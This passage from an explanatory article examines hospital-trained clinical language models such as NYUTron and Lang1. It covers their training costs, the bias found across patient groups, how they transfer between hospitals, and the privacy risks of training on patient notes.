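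The $180,000 covers one successful training run. It excludes the trial runs, the 7-billion-parameter model, the smaller models built for comparison, all the fine-tuning, and staff costs. The paper has 19 authors, several of them supported by grants and fellowships, and its acknowledgements include a separate computing team. A hospital would have to pay staff to extract and clean the notes, connect the model to its record system, and monitor its performance. These recurring costs could easily exceed the computing bill.

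Zhou, Bitterman and colleagues (2024), in *Considerations for health care institutions training large language models*, are much less optimistic. From published training runs, they estimate what larger models would need:

| Model | Hospital text | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 13 billion parameters, from scratch | 800 GB | $127,000 |
| 65 billion parameters, from scratch | 4,000 GB | $3 million |
| 65 billion parameters, further pretraining of an existing model | 500 GB | $400,000 |

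They conclude that most healthcare institutions could not train a model from scratch, and that many would struggle even to continue pretraining an existing one. Data may be the tighter limit, since NYU's 60 billion words come to perhaps 400 GB. Even two decades of notes from a very large system would therefore supply only half the text for the 13-billion-parameter model. Lang1 avoids this problem because it is small and its training data includes web text.

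The two sets of costs are hard to reconcile. By a common rule, training takes six operations per parameter per token. The 13-billion-parameter model would therefore need seven or eight times as much computation as Lang1-1B, yet Zhou and colleagues estimate that it would cost less. NYU's run may have used its processors inefficiently, in which case another hospital could do it for less. Or Zhou and colleagues may have assumed an efficiency that a hospital team is unlikely to reach.

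A small model can recover some of its cost because it is cheaper to run. Reading a token takes about two operations per parameter. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* calculates that a 770-million-parameter clinical model, pretrained from scratch, would become cheaper overall than a ready-made general model with 3 billion parameters after about 40 billion tokens. That is about two and a half years of notes at University of Florida Health if the model performs a single task, and less time if it performs more. But the saving depends on the general model being larger. Lang1-1B costs about as much to run as Llama 3.2 1B, so better predictions would have to justify the cost of pretraining it, and no trial has yet shown what a few points of AUC are worth to a hospital.

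For hospitals that would rather not pretrain, NYU runs the Consortium for Operational Medical AI, which distributes NYUTron to non-profit hospitals and academic medical centres. NYU Langone offers members five starter models, software for building more, and other members' use cases. Membership costs $100,000 a year for three years. The $300,000 total is well above the computing bill for Lang1-1B and hard to reconcile with "almost everyone in healthcare", though it buys help and software as well as a model. Fox reported in 2023 that NYU had also released the code, which other organisations could use to train their own models.

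The consortium's page also claims that hosting GPT-4 around the clock would cost about $500,000 a year, while hosting NYUTron would cost less than $1,000. At the rate of the 2022 study, NYU's hospitals discharge about 88,000 patients a year, so the GPT-4 figure is nearly $6 per discharge for one task. It would make more sense for a hospital with that workload to pay per note. The page cites unpublished internal studies in which GPT-4 did worse than NYUTron on the five tasks. It also says that NYUTron processes a "complete" note, but the published model processes only the first 512 tokens.

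### Control, and what hospitals do in practice

Jiang, Chen and colleagues also argue that a hospital with its own model can protect patient data and update the model as documentation and patients change. A commercial vendor may change its prices or its model with little say from the hospital. This is a strong reason to keep a model on the premises, but an open-weight model offers most of the same control. Lee and colleagues ran theirs on a laptop with 48 GB of memory, without sending patient records to an outside service. *Implementation and User Evaluation of an On-Premise Large Language Model* (2026) surveyed users at a German university hospital that runs a language model on its own premises.

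A hospital that controls its own model also has to monitor it and retrain it when its performance declines. Both NYUTron and Lang1-1B did worse on later notes than on earlier ones.

Some advocates of specialised models would adapt general models rather than have hospitals pretrain their own. Nigam and Glaser (2026) argue in *Healthcare Uses Specialized Language. It Needs Specialized AI, Too* that general models misread the language of medical specialties, and they propose turning these models into specialists with the help of clinical experts. Hospitals can also train a model together. MedTech Spectrum's *Federated AI models enable hospitals to train across decentralised patient records* describes three health systems that jointly trained a model on 122,251 intensive-care stays while each kept its own records. The model kept most of the performance of one trained on pooled data. The method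 could help hospitals with too little text of their own, but it would first need testing on clinical notes, because this model used structured data.

NYU combines its own models with commercial ones. Its nursing-facility tool pairs NYUTron with GPT, using each for what it is good at, so a hospital with one of the strongest in-house teams still relies on a commercial model for part of the job. William Small told Washington Square News that the patient information is not shared with OpenAI. NYU planned to compare showing staff the tool's prediction with hiding it, between September 2026 and March 2027, according to Tundra Space's *AI SNF Discharge Quality Improvement Project*, a copy of a trial registration.

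## Bias, transfer to other hospitals and patient privacy

NYUTron's AUC for readmission is about 80% overall, but Jiang and colleagues found large gaps between departments. The model reached 90.12% in neurology but only 67.95% in internal medicine, and 63.77% among that department's oncology patients. It did best on patients aged 10 to 40, then declined with each decade and was worst on those aged 80 to 90. Among the five most common racial categories in NYU's data, it did best on Chinese patients and worst on Black patients, though these differences were mild.

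Jiang and colleagues suggest that the decline with age occurs because older patients have more complicated illnesses. A shortage of examples does not explain it, since patients in their eighties were the largest age group in the test. The mix of patients also affects the AUC, which is based on ranking pairs of patients. Across a whole hospital, many pairs are easy to rank, such as a healthy 25-year-old after a minor operation and an 85-year-old with heart failure. Among old and very sick patients, few pairs are easy, so the AUC falls even if the model works in the same way.

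*Generalization in Healthcare AI*, the study of four New York hospitals, shows a similar pattern. Its model had an AUC of 73.6% overall, but 64.75% for patients over 60 and 58.08% for those with the most severe comorbidity. The model ranks patients least well where readmission is most common. In the group with the most severe comorbidity, 33% of notes preceded a readmission, compared with 9.4% in the group with the least. The low AUCs in these groups are not proof of unfair treatment.

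Jiang, Chen and colleagues compared Lang1's performance across patient groups using discharge notes from 2024. The model did best on patients aged 10 to 15 and worst on those aged 85 to 90. It also did better on women than on men, and on patients from Brooklyn than on those from Queens. By race, it did best on Middle Eastern or North African patients and worst on Asian Indian patients. These rankings compare only averages, and some groups were small.

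The age pattern appears in all three studies, so it is probably real. The ranking by race is much less stable. In the four-hospital study, the AUC for Black patients was only about one percentage point below that for white patients (71.71% against 72.68%). The lowest AUC, 57.82%, was for Native Hawaiian and other Pacific Islander patients, who accounted for 704 of the notes used for fine-tuning.

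Even equal AUCs would not show that a model serves two groups equally well. Take an invented example with two groups of 100 patients, ten of whom return in each group:

| Invented scores | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who return | ten at 0.10 | five at 0.10, five at 0.05 |
| Patients who do not return | 90 at 0.02 | 90 at 0.02 |
| AUC | 100% | 100% |
| Returning patients flagged at 0.07 | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

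In both groups, every patient who returns scores higher than every patient who does not, so the ranking is perfect. But at NYU's alert threshold of 0.07, the model misses half of the returning patients in group B.

In the four-hospital study, patients who paid for their own care had the highest AUC of any insurance group, 77.78%, but also the highest calibration error. Their calibration error, the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual rates, was 0.38, compared with 0.22 for patients with private or government insurance. A fixed threshold could therefore produce quite different results for them, even though the model ranks them well. A hospital needs the recall and false alarm rate for each group at the threshold it uses to find out which patients the model is missing.

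### What the readmission label leaves out

All of these tests rely on the label being right, but NYU's label records only whether patients came back, even if they needed care and didn't return. A patient who went to another health system, stayed away because of the cost, or died at home would normally count as "not readmitted". A model trained on such labels learns to give similar patients low scores, and the tests then count those scores as correct.

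The insurance figures show why this is hard to detect. In the four-hospital study, the readmission rate was 6.3% for patients who paid for themselves, 11.2% for those with private insurance and 20.3% for those with government insurance. Government programmes cover many elderly and disabled people, so their higher rate is not surprising. The low rate among self-paying patients could mean that they were healthier or that they stayed away to avoid a second bill, and the readmission label does not distinguish between the two.

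Ziad Obermeyer, a named reviewer of the NYUTron paper, had already documented this kind of bias in a 2019 study in *Science*. He and his colleagues examined a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to select patients for extra care. It predicted healthcare costs as a stand-in for medical need. But health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so at the same risk score Black patients were considerably sicker. The researchers calculated that correcting this would raise the Black share of patients selected for extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%.

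Readmission is a different proxy from cost, so that result does not show that NYUTron has the same bias. A hospital could check for it by taking patients with the same NYUTron score and comparing their test results, deaths after discharge and admissions to other hospitals across groups. AUC cannot be used to detect this bias because it is measured against the same label the model was trained on.

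### Manhattan, Brooklyn and Boston

A hospital that adopts a model from elsewhere may have different patients, physicians and ways of writing notes. Jiang and colleagues tested the effect of such differences at two NYU hospitals, Tisch Hospital in Manhattan and NYU Langone Hospital–Brooklyn. They pretrained one model on notes from Manhattan, one on notes from Brooklyn and one on notes from all four NYU hospitals. They then fine-tuned each on readmission labels from Manhattan or Brooklyn and tested every combination at both hospitals.

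The model pretrained on notes from all four hospitals did best in both tests, possibly because its notes were more varied or simply more numerous. Every pretrained model also did better when fine-tuned on data from the hospital where it was tested than on data from the other hospital. This was true in Brooklyn even though its dataset had only 113,275 notes, compared with Manhattan's 296,519.

Oermann told NYU Langone that the team had expected performance to drop between the two hospitals "because the patient populations are different", and that local fine-tuning had "salvaged" it. Discharge notes are also longer in the Brooklyn dataset, averaging about 1,260 words compared with 855 in Manhattan, so NYUTron's 512-token limit cuts off more of a typical Brooklyn note.

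The team also tried NYUTron on MIMIC-III, an older release of the public Boston records, using 52,726 discharge notes from intensive care. They compared it with BioClinicalBERT, a model of the same design and size whose pretraining had included the Boston notes themselves. After fine-tuning on Boston labels, the AUCs were:

| Labelled Boston notes | NYUTron | BioClinicalBERT |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 57.22% | 53.64% |
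| 10,000 | 65.56% | 59.14% |
| 42,180 | 67.04% | 63.24% |

NYUTron had the better result even though its pretraining data included none of Boston's notes. This counts against the argument that a hospital should pretrain on its own text, since another hospital's model was the better starting point. But NYUTron's 67% in Boston was still almost 13 points below its result at NYU. Some of that gap probably comes from the Boston patients, who had all been in intensive care, rather than from the change of hospital.

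Lang1 transferred even without Boston labels. A version fine-tuned only on NYU readmissions came within 1.2 points of one fine-tuned on Boston's, and the differences for death and length of stay were similarly small. Llama 3.2 1B, a general-purpose model, predicted Boston readmissions 2.5 points better after fine-tuning on NYU's labels than on Boston's own. The advantage disappeared when the team cut the NYU dataset to the size of the Boston one, so it seems to have come from NYU's larger number of labels. A hospital with few labelled notes may be able to use another hospital's.

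### A hospital where the model failed

The four-hospital study is a warning against relying on this. It isn't an independent test of NYUTron. Salman Rahman and colleagues, who include Oermann, redacted the health system's name for blind review, but they started from NYUTron's weights and describe the same pretraining notes. They fine-tuned one shared model on admission notes from all four hospitals, then a separate model for each hospital. These are the AUCs for readmission on later notes:

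| Hospital | Notes for local fine-tuning | Shared model | Local model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102,275 | 74.60% | 73.95% |
| 2 | 51,545 | 73.04% | 73.22% |
| 3 | 4,502 | 69.90% | 71.57% |
| 4 | 3,451 | 51.20% | 57.21% |

Rahman and colleagues report that local fine-tuning raised AUC by 0.25% to 11.74%. These are relative increases, equal to 0.18 to 6.01 points of AUC, and they leave out the largest hospital, where AUC fell slightly. Local fine-tuning also made the probabilities more reliable at three of the four hospitals, which matters for any alert with a fixed threshold. At Hospital 3, the calibration error fell from 0.27 to 0.08.

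At Hospital 4, the shared model predicted which patients would return barely better than chance, and 57% is still too low to be of much use. Unfamiliar language was probably not the problem, because NYUTron's pretraining had included notes from all four hospitals and the model predicted hidden words in Hospital 4's notes about as well as in the others'.

An easier test would have hidden this failure. On notes from the same years as the training data, the shared model scored 70.9% at Hospital 4, almost 20 points higher than on later notes. Rahman and colleagues tried adding notes on similar patients from the other hospitals, which raised that score to 74.82% but lowered the result on later notes to 49.98%. The small number of local labels is a likely cause, though not the only possible one. When they gave Hospitals 1 and 2 equal numbers of labels, Hospital 1 still did better. (Hospital 4 probably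 had few test notes as well, so its exact figures are uncertain.)

On this evidence, weak transfer is a better argument for local testing than for local pretraining. A model built by Hospital 4's own health system failed there, while in Boston an outside model beat one pretrained on local notes. A single test is not enough either, since Jiang and colleagues found that NYUTron's AUC in July was the second lowest of any month and the most variable. They speculate that this is because new physicians start in July and write differently.

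### Identifying details in the training notes

The NYU team did not remove identifying details from NYUTron's training notes, although the developers of GatorTron, the Florida model, had removed them from theirs. NYU Langone's institutional review board, which oversees research ethics, approved the NYUTron project, and Lang1 has approval under the same protocol number. The NYUTron paper's ethics statement does not mention patient consent. US research rules allow a board to waive consent for studies of existing records when asking every patient would be impracticable.

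A hospital that runs the model in-house doesn't have to send notes to a vendor. But a model can memorise parts of its training text, and anyone who obtains the model may be able to recover some of them. This matters more once the hospital shares the model, as NYU does through its consortium, than while it stays with hospital staff who already have access to the records.

On the consortium's page, NYU Langone also invites companies and government bodies to enquire, and describes the model as built on the original 7.25 million notes. The page mentions neither privacy safeguards nor retraining on de-identified text, though the membership agreement may cover both. In *NYU Medical Foundation Models*, NYU Langone lists privacy and bias among the risks of its models and states that it decides on access model by model.

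Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?*, tried to recover patient information from a BERT model trained on MIMIC-III to see whether such a model could be released safely. Simple methods could not extract anything meaningful. This is somewhat reassuring for NYUTron, which has the same basic design, but stronger methods might succeed.

Models that write text can leak much more. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) reports that a fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters reproduced 3,192 items of protected health information in 10,000 responses, counting items rather than patients. NYUTron has about a seventieth as many parameters and writes no text, so the result does not apply to it directly. But its pretrained version can still fill in missing words, while the fine-tuned version returns only a probability.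 A hospital therefore reveals less by letting others submit notes and receive predictions than by handing over the pretrained model.

The privacy risk also depends on what an attacker already knows. Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, cite NYUTron as an example of such models entering clinical work. They tested a different kind of model, trained on coded records, to see whether it would reveal infectious disease, substance abuse or mental illness. Its AUC was between 55% and 62% when they gave it only a patient's age, and between 72% and 75% when they gave it the first 50 codes in the record.

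Some of that is ordinary medical inference. The model predicted HIV for a patient with a very low count of one type of immune cell, as a physician might. It also predicted alcohol abuse for a 48-year-old from a prompt that gave little more than a history of falls, and Tonekaboni and colleagues flagged that case for further checks. They found no statistically significant sign that the model revealed whose records it had trained on, but they warn that people with rare diagnoses are easier to identify. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) makes a similar distinction for a model trained on notes, separating passages that reveal something about a patient from standard phrases that recur across records.

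### The limits of de-identification

One precaution is to remove identifying details before training. *Open Data Sharing in Clinical Research and Participants Privacy* (2025) describes two ways to do this under HIPAA, the US health privacy law. The Safe Harbor method removes 18 types of information, such as names and addresses. Alternatively, an expert certifies that the risk of re-identification is minimal.

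Software that removes these details also has problems transferring between hospitals. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a trained model that found only 39% of the names in a set of nursing notes, while dictionary-based tools found 97%. A hospital would have to test such software on its own notes too.

Oermann's group has since argued that even careful removal of identifying details is not enough. In *Paradox of De-identification*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran 222,949 NYU notes on 170,283 patients through a standard de-identification tool. They then fine-tuned an ordinary BERT model to guess the patient's sex, borough, insurance type and neighborhood income level, as well as the note's year and month, from what remained. It guessed sex correctly more than 99.7% of the time. For borough, its AUC was 78.35%, compared with 82.78% on the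 original notes and 58.57% with only the diagnosis. They argue that illness and daily life both depend on who a person is and where they live, so a note that is still medically useful will also contain clues to identity.

The team then simulated an attacker who matches these guesses against a database of patients and picks one of the matches at random. The chance of success is the chance that all the guesses are right, divided by the number of people who match. If the guesses were right for 34% of patients and left 100 candidates each time, the chance would be 0.34%. The highest risk the team found was also 0.34%, about 37 times the 0.0091% from always guessing the most common answers. At that rate, the attacker would correctly identify about 58 of the roughly 17,000 patients in the test.

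The experiment gave the attacker unusual advantages, including labelled notes from the same hospital and a database that covered every patient. But a real attacker might do better than a random pick by searching social media. Jiang, Liu and colleagues also apply the 0.34% to 278 million urban Americans and conclude that more than 800,000 could be exposed. That estimate is unreliable because many more people in a national database would match each set of guesses, which would lower the chance of picking the right one.

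They recommend stricter access for riskier data, regular audits, and telling patients when and how others use their records. They also argue that models fine-tuned on de-identified notes need the same privacy protection as the notes. If they are right, the case for protecting NYUTron is even stronger, because it learned from notes with the identifying details left in. Removing those details might reduce accuracy only slightly, since GatorTron, a larger model trained on de-identified notes, matched NYUTron at NYU. NYU would need to retrain NYUTron on de-identified notes to find out.
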